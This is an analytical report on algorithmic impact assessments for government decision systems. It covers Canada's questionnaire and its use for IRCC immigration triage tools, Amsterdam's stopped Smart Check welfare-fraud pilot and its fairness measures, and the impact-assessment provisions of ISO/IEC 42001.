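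Hall's argument is a good reason to have levels, but a weaker reason to calculate them by addition. The Australian tool also produces a single rating, but the highest risk determines it. Some European methods rate each right separately without combining the ratings. One advantage of addition over the Australian rule is that it can identify a system with a moderate problem in every area, none of them alarming alone. A department could use both, with a total to reflect overall risk and a minimum level for any system with a "very high" harm, but the published scoring rules contain no such minimum.

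### Unknown answers and self-scoring

The Secretariat instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. For risk questions, however, it can make a poorly understood system look safer. A department that bought its software and does not know whether the algorithm is hard to explain would record it as easy to explain, which would lower its score.

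The 2025 wording deals with part of this problem. Officials can now answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the clients and whether the data contain biases. They must explain why, which puts the uncertainty on the public record. In May 2026, the questionnaire still included the instruction to choose the lowest score.

Two assessments from Employment and Social Development Canada show how much depends on the person who fills in the form. The department built a machine-learning model to sort old unemployment insurance claims, which staff have to recalculate when new information arrives. The model predicts whether the benefit would go up, go down or stay the same, so that staff can close the cases where nothing would change. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-time run of the model reported a raw score of 27 and Level II. A second assessment with the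 same title, for a closely related model that handles the continuing workload, reported a higher raw score, 30, but a lower level, Level I, at which the department needed neither a peer review nor a notice to claimants.

One cause is that the department had moved to version 0.10.0, where 30 points is only 24% of the maximum. Another is that the department changed one answer. In the first assessment, it answered yes to whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the second, it answered no. With the old answer, the score would have been 33 points, or 26%, and the model would have been at Level II. The two projects differ somewhat, so both answers may have been honest, but the form didn't require an explanation for either.

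The written answers also became less informative. In the first assessment, the department described the worst case, in which the model wrongly closes the claim of someone who was owed money, and estimated a median loss of $300 and an average loss of $900. In the second, it mentioned the same worst case but left out the amounts. To justify its low ratings for rights and for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, it pasted in a paragraph that describes how the model reduces the backlog and contains nothing about rights or equality.

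An outside expert might have objected, but the directive requires one only from Level II upwards, so a department whose own answers put it at Level I escapes the review that could have corrected them. Departments also choose their reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. They can still choose well. For a related work permit tool, IRCC chose data scientists at the foreign ministry, and IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* records that their task included validating the impact assessment itself. They were more independent than reviewers inside IRCC would have been, though they work for the same government.

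The Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for documentary evidence, but departments don't have to work with its team on an assessment. Benoit Deshaies, the other official Kaye interviewed, acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality. He thought they had improved since the early years, when IT departments often completed them without anyone who knew about law or social effects. He also thought they were better when a department consulted his team.

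Publication also gives outsiders some chance to check the answers. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, has criticised the process, but IRCC's assessments are the main public source on the systems that handle his clients' cases. The supporting documents can be more useful to outsiders than the score. For the tool that the foreign ministry reviewed, IRCC also published its Gender-based Analysis Plus, from which Tao and other lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants. The scored form for the work permit tools contains no comparable detail about their rules.

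### Changes since 2019

The government began work on the questionnaire before the directive existed. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper on the design, lists several reasons for having one. An assessment helps officials make informed decisions and comply with the law, and a transparent one can win public confidence. It is also evidence of due diligence, which may limit liability. The prospect of limiting liability gives departments an incentive to complete the form, but not necessarily to disclose alarming findings.

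The first version of the questionnaire had about 57 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. Version 0.10.0 had 85, and the current version has 106. The introduction to the online questionnaire said version 0.10.0 could be completed in as little as 35 minutes. Kaye counted 22 published assessments across the federal government by August 2024, nearly half of them from IRCC. It is hard to tell whether the count is low because there are few systems, because some are exempt, or because some departments have not complied.

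The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised the directive three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Before the second revision, its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified problems with, among other things, the directive's scope, explanations to clients, peer review and the timing of publication. The 2023 text extended the scope and added duties on bias testing and data governance, and the form gained questions on the reasons for automation and on people with disabilities. Planned reviews of the directive have become less frequent, going from every six months in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) to every two years in the 2023 text.

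The 2025 revision changed the questions about harm the most. Officials used to rate the impact a decision "will likely" have and now rate the impact it "could" have, which should make them think about bad outcomes as well as typical ones. They must also consider whether any variables stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity, and which clients the system would harm most.

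The 2025 wording omits the question about very high stakes. IRCC's yes to that question was the clearest sign in the work permit assessment that its ratings of harm might be too low. But officials must now rate the harm to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks. For the work permit tools, that would cover an eligible applicant whose routine case the rules failed to recognise.

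## Canada's visa triage system: the published assessment and the applicants' view

IRCC also runs software that sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada. Some of this system's rules come from machine learning on officers' past decisions, whereas staff wrote all the rules in IRCC's work permit tools. A July 2026 paper by University of Toronto researchers compares the visa system's published assessment with what applicants write online.

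### How the system sorts applications

Like the work permit tools, the system can make only positive eligibility decisions. A visitor's eligibility depends on factors such as whether they can pay for the trip and will leave Canada afterwards. *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions*, a 2022 report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration, describes the following steps.

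1. Rules that experienced officers wrote pick out complex applications, for instance from someone with a criminal conviction or from a child who is travelling alone and needs a consent letter. These go straight to an officer.
2. A model sorts the remaining applications into three tiers by complexity.
3. Applications in the simplest tier automatically pass the eligibility test. Officers assess eligibility themselves in the other two tiers.
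4. Officers check admissibility and make every final decision. They can also reopen the question of eligibility for an application that the system has passed.

The model is a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the applicant. In a very simple tree, the first question might be whether she has visited Canada before, the next whether that was in the past ten years, and so on to an end point that predicts approval or refusal. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on documents obtained under access-to-information law, describes how IRCC built the tree for China. Statistical software tried millions of combinations of characteristics from old applications and made rules from those that were consistently associated with the same decision. Each application fits only one path through the tree, so an analyst can trace how it got its result.

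The method reproduces whatever officers usually did, for good reasons or bad. If they used to doubt eligible applicants from one region, the software would find few patterns of approval there. Several witnesses raised this concern with the House of Commons committee. IRCC also retrains the model with data about visitors who broke the conditions of their stay. Outsiders cannot inspect this data, as the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2022) pointed out to the same committee in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*.

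Each day, officers check 10% of the applications in the simplest tier against the system's results. This can catch applicants the system wrongly passed, but not eligible applicants it left in a slower tier. If today's officers share their predecessors' assumptions, they will tend to agree with the system's results.

IRCC began using the system in 2018, with one model for applications from China and another for those from India. In January 2022, it updated both models and added a third for the rest of the world, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister. By then the system had helped to process more than a million applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that officers could assess the eligibility of simple applications 87% faster with the system. That figure doesn't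 include the admissibility check or time spent in a queue.

### The assessment and the peer review

IRCC published its assessment on 21 January 2022, according to *Q-1772* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. Three days later, IRCC announced that the system would sort visitor visa applications from every country. The system had already been sorting applications from China for nearly four years, so only the worldwide extension came after the assessment.

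The system was rated Level II, moderate impact. IRCC chose "little to no impact" for rights and freedoms, on the grounds that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows immigration law.

IRCC made much the same argument for its work permit tools. According to the assessment, the system should not influence officers because they don't know the sorting rules and get no information about its analysis. But this again does little to address applicants whose eligibility the system does not approve, because an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that outcome. Here too, IRCC relies on training to keep officers from holding it against the applicant, and there appears to be no public evidence on how well the training works.

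The assessment also lists many safeguards, including bias tests, audit trails and a log of the times officers overrode the system. IRCC repeatedly notes that the supporting documents are not public. It consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, had reviewed the system in 2018, concentrating on the modelling. Its reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the decision tree for its transparency. They examined how IRCC had split its data between training and testing and handled the small number of refusals. When refusals are rare, a model can look accurate by predicting approval for nearly everyone, so IRCC trained the model on a reduced share of the cases that weren't refused. The reviewers endorsed retraining every three months and suggested trying more complex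 models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

The reviewers paid little attention to how officers decide on applications after they are sorted. In its description of the assessment on the open data portal, IRCC warns that the review does not cover everything in the directive, which took effect a year later. The review also predates the third model, so the reviewers can't have tested the rules that now sort applications from most countries.

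### The Toronto study

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) labelled passages of the assessment and the peer review by theme, and grouped the themes under administrative procedure, officers' judgement and the algorithm. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts by content into 42 clusters, and the researchers found three that were specifically about visitor visas. One was about refusals and how to strengthen an application, one about delays, and one about when and how to apply. The researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts in these three clusters, about 5% of the total, and compared them with the official documents.

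Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the documents and the applicants' experience. The first concerns access to the decision logic. The study's title comes from a post about a man who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had reported having C$1,500 for his time in Canada, and the refusal letter cited insufficient finances. The friend who posted the story asked, "Is this not enough?" In threads like this, other users recommend proof of property or a letter from an employer, and try to work out what officers want by comparing their results. Applicants with unusual cases find fewer people to compare with. Das and colleagues also worry that such guesswork may tempt applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which would mean more checks and longer delays for everyone.

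A decision tree may well be easy to interpret, as the peer reviewers thought, but only for someone allowed to see it. Outsiders learn little from the form because only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. IRCC can report that it tests for bias without describing the test or its result.

The second gap concerns nationality and location. One applicant, an Afghan living in Kuwait, listed earlier trips to Britain and Turkey and asked whether to apply alone or with family. Others wondered whether an American visa would speed things up. According to the official documents, the system applies the same criteria to everyone. Das and colleagues found that the assessment covered gender bias but had little on nationality or wealth. The applicants have some reason to suspect that nationality matters, since IRCC has separate models for China, India and everywhere else. Separate models are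 not necessarily unfair, and could be more accurate. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how many eligible applicants from each country are placed in each tier.

The third gap is about waiting. A pregnant woman wrote on Reddit that she had applied for her parents to visit because she needed their support when the baby arrived in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and she was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later. IRCC's assessment treats a refusal as reversible, which is formally true because people can apply again, but a visa granted in December would come too late for the birth. This criticism is the most convincing of the three because it does not depend on how typical her case is. Many people want a visa for a particular date, and an assessor could have seen that without reading applicants' posts.

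Das and colleagues add that the system speeds up applications that were already simple but does little for people with complicated ones. IRCC says that complexity will always affect how long an application takes. As with the work permit tools, determining whether the slower tiers have gained or lost would require waiting times for each group.

### How much the triage explains

Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. The forums are mostly useful to people who read English, and someone whose visa arrived quickly has less reason to post. Das and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the posts as individual accounts, not as a measure of public opinion. The clusters are also imperfect. One post they quote to illustrate the effects of waiting is about a job offer and a "second permit", which sounds like a work permit.

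A larger difficulty is that officers make all the refusals, and the applicants in the study rarely mentioned algorithms. The man with the layover may have had a strict or hurried officer. Officers can also use Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that displays many applications together and helps draft refusal notes. The House of Commons committee found that in 2021 officers refused 42% of the visitor visa applications they processed with Chinook, compared with an average of 26%. The difference doesn't show that Chinook causes refusals, because officers use it only for overseas applications, while the average includes applications from people already in Canada.

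The posts are therefore good evidence of what applicants don't know and how a delay can harm them, but they can't show that the triage led to any refusals. A better test would be to compare officers' decisions on very similar applications that the system had put in different tiers, though only IRCC has the data to do this.

Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, reviewed Federal Court cases about the Chinook software and found that applicants who object to it must connect it to a specific error, such as ignored evidence. Judges do overturn refusals when the officer's reasons fail to address the evidence, whatever software the officer used. The triage is even harder to challenge. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*) that there is no formal way to contest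 a triage classification. The records that applicants can obtain do not clearly show whether automated sorting played a role.

IRCC replied to the same outlet that officers assess applications "fairly and consistently", regardless of country of origin, and that its tools do not make or alter decisions. It added that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review each rule before it is used, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

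These protections guard against a bad decision by an officer. They do less for an applicant who suspects that the sorting delayed her application, because the written reasons explain the refusal, not how the application was sorted. IRCC could tell applicants whether the system had passed them on eligibility, but it would have to weigh this against the risk that people would pool the answers and work out the rules.

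IRCC also described its tools to New Canadian Media as "primarily rules-based", though it had told Parliament in 2023 that the visa triage uses artificial intelligence. Both descriptions can be correct, because the software applies rules, some of which machine learning derived from past decisions. An applicant who read only the "rules-based" description would not learn about the use of past decisions, which is the main reason to worry about bias.

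### The federal AI register and the number of assessments

In its reply, IRCC also pointed to the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a study that Das also led, analysed all 409 systems in the register. They belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and about 86% are intended for government employees. The entries describe what each system does and what it should achieve, usually greater efficiency. They contain much less about how staff learn to use the system, how uncertain its results are and what officers do with them. For instance, the border agency's Fuzzy Search uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry has almost nothing on how officers interpret a flag.

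Chinook is not in the register under that name. IRCC has long maintained that Chinook does not use AI, so the omission may result from how the government defined the register's scope. The directive on automated decisions, however, is not limited to AI. IRCC now includes in its list of tools an assessment "in progress" for a processing aid that puts application information into one spreadsheet, a description that fits Chinook.

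*Bureaucratic Silences* also found few completed impact assessments among the register's entries, and cites a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools (about 12) had a public government assessment. Kaye counted 22 assessments for the World Privacy Forum in August 2024, so the two counts must have used different lists or dates. There seems to be no later total for the whole government. The Government of Canada has published at least one assessment since, for study permit extensions, which it added to its portal in November 2025. IRCC alone had published at least ten by then.

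Readers can't tell from the register how many assessments are missing. Its published fields include the supplier, the data sources and the main users, but apparently not whether the directive applies, so an exempt system looks the same as one whose department has failed to assess it.

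## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: tests, consultation and a stopped pilot

Amsterdam was far more open than IRCC about its bias tests. It built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and summary test results. Outsiders can therefore compare what the city expected before launch with what happened afterwards.

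### The childcare benefits scandal and the Dutch assessment

The city started designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. These figures are from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

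Also in 2021, Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the Dutch interior ministry. A team of officials discusses a long list of questions and writes down its answers and reasons. The assessment produces no score. *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), the English edition, has four parts. The question counts below come from Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated completed assessments for the ministry.

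| Part | What the team discusses | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The problem, the objective, the public values at stake, the legal basis, who is responsible | 8 |
| What? | The quality of the data, and the algorithm's accuracy and transparency | 23 |
| How? | What officials do with the output, how they will explain and evaluate the system | 19 |
| Fundamental rights | Which rights the algorithm infringes, how seriously, and whether anything justifies it | 7 |

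A project leader, a lawyer and an expert on the policy area take part throughout. A citizen panel or an interest group may join only for the first part, when the team defines the problem and the purpose.

Gerards, Muis and colleagues revised *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* in February 2026. In the rights part, the team doing the assessment now brainstorms which rights the algorithm could affect, and a lawyer checks whether legislation or case law already settles the matter. If not, the team judges how important the threatened aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm would restrict it. It then rates the infringement as light, medium or serious. A serious infringement is acceptable only if the algorithm is likely to be very effective and nothing milder would work. Otherwise the team has to go "back to the drawing board". A new fifth part covers the final weighing of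 interests, which Gerards and colleagues concede can never be entirely rational. A senior official or politician then decides whether to go ahead and whether to accept the residual risks.

The assessment is still not compulsory. In March 2022, two members of parliament asked the government, in *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), to require it whenever algorithms would be used to evaluate people or make decisions about them, before such use began. The House of Representatives adopted the motion and, in 2023, a similar one on high-risk algorithms. In *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025), a letter to the Senate, the ministry wrote that it recommends the assessment and that central government agreed in 2022 to use this tool or a comparable one for new high-risk AI. The ministry promised to report by the end of 2026 on whether to make such assessments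 more binding. Article 27 of the AI Act will require many public bodies to assess high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the original start date of August 2026.

### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. In those cases, Bodaar told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

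Smart Check would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare may have to repay the excess.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56. One employee would then check whether the case deserved an investigation, another would investigate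 it, and a third would make the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Like Canada's visa triage, the model could therefore pick up any bias in officials' earlier decisions, even without data on ethnicity.

### Assessments, approvals and objections

The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, the IAMA, a separate AI impact assessment, a quick scan of information security and an "Ethical Guide". So Amsterdam carried out the formal fundamental rights assessment. The entry links to the data protection assessment but not to the IAMA, and dates neither. The IAMA cannot have informed the decision to start the project, which was made two years before the IAMA existed.

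A completed IAMA can also be poorly answered. Blijden and colleagues examined ten from unnamed organisations. Four had full, reasoned answers to most questions, and six had many answers that were incomplete or beside the point. The officials too often wrote from their organisation's perspective rather than that of the citizens the algorithm might affect. Only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry approached had responded, and they may have been the more confident ones. All five found that the exercise had started a conversation about ethics, though this might not be apparent from the completed form.

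Amsterdam also sought outside opinions. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. It was opposed by the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare clients. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, after hearing its comments, removed several variables, including age. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

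Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because of how its members felt about the benefits system as a whole. He may have been right. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. But a group's consistent opposition can also be a considered answer to the question it was there to discuss. The council could change the list of variables, but its objection to the whole project had no effect.

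Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city on AI, objected too. He thought it was wrong to judge people by patterns in data about past behaviour. He also warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas, and that this discrimination would be hard to detect.

### The first bias test

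The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

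The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They showed the opposite bias to the model and were more likely to needlessly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

To say that a model wrongly flags one group "more", one has to choose a measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model.

| Measure | What it captures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
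|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city decided to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

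### What reweighting changed

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between features common among migrants and a need for investigation. The difference in the false positive share between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

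The model improved on the city's chosen measure but got worse on others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, grew substantially. The original figures show how this can happen. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the model correctly flagged 209 Dutch and 354 non-Dutch people, and wrongly flagged 137 Dutch and 177 non-Dutch people. Suppose the city had reduced the 177 to 137 and changed nothing else. The false positive shares would have been equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate would have widened, because the rate would have stayed at 40% for Dutch people and fallen from 33% to 28% for non-Dutch people.

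The change would also have treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating unequally. The figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. With 137 wrongful flags per 1,000 applicants in each group, 26% of these Dutch applicants would be flagged, compared with 34% of the non-Dutch applicants. Equal false positive shares lead to unequal false positive rates whenever one group has more real errors than another. It is less certain that the groups really differed in this way, because the labels came from officials' own judgements.

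Lighthouse Reports describes trade-offs between fairness measures as mathematically guaranteed when the true rates differ between groups. This is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, but no useful model could close all of them. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, because a bias test cannot determine it.

The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality increased this difference. The city later explained that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

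### The live pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists it as April to July.

The model flagged more people than the city had expected to investigate, although the aim was to flag fewer. It was only about as good as caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

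Accounts of the pilot differ, so the comparison with caseworkers is less certain. The Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results, and some of the difference could come from a change in who applied.

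De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

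The register now describes Smart Check as "out of use", but its entry still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and reduces needless investigations. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot contradicted both claims.

### Why the earlier tests did not predict the pilot

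The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. In the training data, more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A cut-off that works where problems are common produces many false alarms where they are rare. Suppose a model flags half of the people with a real problem and a quarter of everyone else. If 500 out of 1,000 people have a real problem, it flags 250 people correctly and 125 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 35 correctly and more than 230 wrongly.

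Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off above 0.56. But it had also tested the model on recent applications before the pilot, so the unusual training data do not fully explain why the city expected fewer investigations.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The city had corrected a gap it measured in one set of applications, and the pilot began at least a year after the last of them. If the mix of applicants or their circumstances had changed by then, the same correction could have been too strong. Chance may also have contributed, because dividing 1,600 applications by sex or nationality leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group.

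The labels are another possible cause. The city acknowledged that officials had to use their own interpretation to decide whether a case was "investigation-worthy". An investigator who rechecks an old file may judge it differently from one who can ask a current applicant for bank statements. In the pilot, the model's wrongful flags fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' had. This could be a coincidence or reflect how officials decide which flags are wrong.

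The journalists could not investigate these possibilities themselves because EU data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Instead, they wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists received separate totals for each of eight demographic characteristics, which cannot reveal the combinations de Zwart worried about. When the city reran its analysis, it failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed somewhat from those in its bias report, but they led to the same conclusions.

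### Whether the process worked

On a favourable view, Amsterdam did what a careful government should. It first tested the model on applicants who faced no consequences, measured its caseworkers against the same standard, and required the model to be fair and to outperform people in the pilot. When the model did neither, the city stopped the pilot within months, despite years of work and the wishes of the project team. The extra flags did harm applicants in the pilot, but the harm was small compared with that of the childcare benefits scandal.

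Critics say the city never properly decided whether it should profile welfare applicants at all. De Zwart told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that officials had used every responsible AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start. She felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote, and wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

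The FRAIA includes the question of why a problem requires an algorithm. Its weakness here is that the project team answers that question, usually together with the official who commissioned the work. Amsterdam's Participation Council gave a clear negative answer two months before the first bias test, but it had no power to stop the project. The project ended because of the pilot, and nothing in the public record suggests that the FRAIA contributed.

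After ending the project, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. On the caseworkers' bias, Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always called the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

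The favourable view is convincing about the testing, which exposed a poor model before the city made it permanent. It is much less convincing about the decision to build a model at all. In 2019, elected councillors could have debated whether to profile welfare applicants without waiting for test results, and that debate would have been necessary even if the model had been fairer.

Other Dutch public bodies still use software to select cases for checks. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter to parliament, the interior ministry called discrimination an inherent risk of such selection and acknowledged that agencies do not yet test for it systematically. The agencies that researchers interviewed did not mention in their decisions that automated selection had been used, though some were working on adding this.

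## ISO/IEC 42001: impact assessment as part of a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI, whereas the Canadian and Dutch questionnaires each cover a single system. An organisation that follows the standard sets up an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, processes and records it uses to control that work. One of the required processes is an impact assessment. The organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it follows the standard.

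The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard, formally titled *Information technology* (2023), is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, so it could apply to a software company or to a charity that buys a chatbot. National standards bodies can adopt it as their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), for example, reproduces the text without changes.

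### The management cycle

ISO's management system standards, including those on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), share their clause numbers and much of their wording. A company that already has an internal auditor and a document archive for information security can use both for AI as well.

| Stage | Clauses | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Context and leadership | 4, 5 | Decides what the management system covers, adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibility |
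| Planning | 6 | Sets objectives, defines how it will assess risks and impacts, chooses controls |
| Support | 7 | Provides resources and competent staff, keeps records |
| Operation | 8 | Carries out the assessments and applies the controls |
| Checking | 9 | Monitors results, audits itself, reports to top management |
| Improvement | 10 | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

The cycle then starts again. If a company finds that a team launched a tool without an assessment, it has to deal with both the tool and the cause, which might be that the purchasing department didn't know an assessment was required.

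The organisation decides what its management system covers. A bank could include its lending models and leave out the software in its personnel department, as long as it considers its circumstances and obligations and documents the scope.

The standard's term "interested party" includes anyone who believes a decision affects them, such as a rejected job applicant. Under clause 4.2, however, the organisation also decides which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address.

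### The provisions on impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 contains the main requirements. The organisation must define a process for assessing how its development, provision or use of AI could affect individuals, groups and societies. Each assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also consider the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions, so a bank that moves a chatbot to a second country can't rely solely on its original assessment. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment.

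The clause does not include a list of rights, a rating scale or a minimum set of participants. For systems where safety or privacy is critical, the organisation can add a specialised assessment of that subject. The organisation defines who its interested parties are and can share results with them "where appropriate", whereas Canadian departments have to publish their results. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on what a completed assessment should contain.

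Clause 6.1.4 belongs to the planning stage. Clause 8.4, in the operation stage, requires the organisation to carry out the assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change, and to keep the results. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a final draft of the standard with its own AI risk framework and matched clause 8.4 with the framework's guidance on ongoing monitoring and periodic review.

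The organisation chooses the interval between assessments. Unlike Canada's directive, neither clause sets an explicit deadline for the first assessment. The timing is clearer for changes to an existing system, because an assessment is required when a change is proposed, while the organisation can still alter or drop it.

Annex A of the standard also lists controls, which are measures for managing risk. Four of them concern impact assessment, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one. The examples in the last column come from *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, a summary by ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software.

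| Control | What the organisation does | Examples of what to cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.2 | Establishes an assessment process | When an assessment is necessary, who does it, how the results will influence design or use |
| A.5.3 | Documents the results and keeps them for a set period | Foreseeable misuse, good and bad effects, the demographic groups concerned, human oversight |
| A.5.4 | Assesses effects on individuals and groups | Legal position, life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being, the needs of children, older people and workers |
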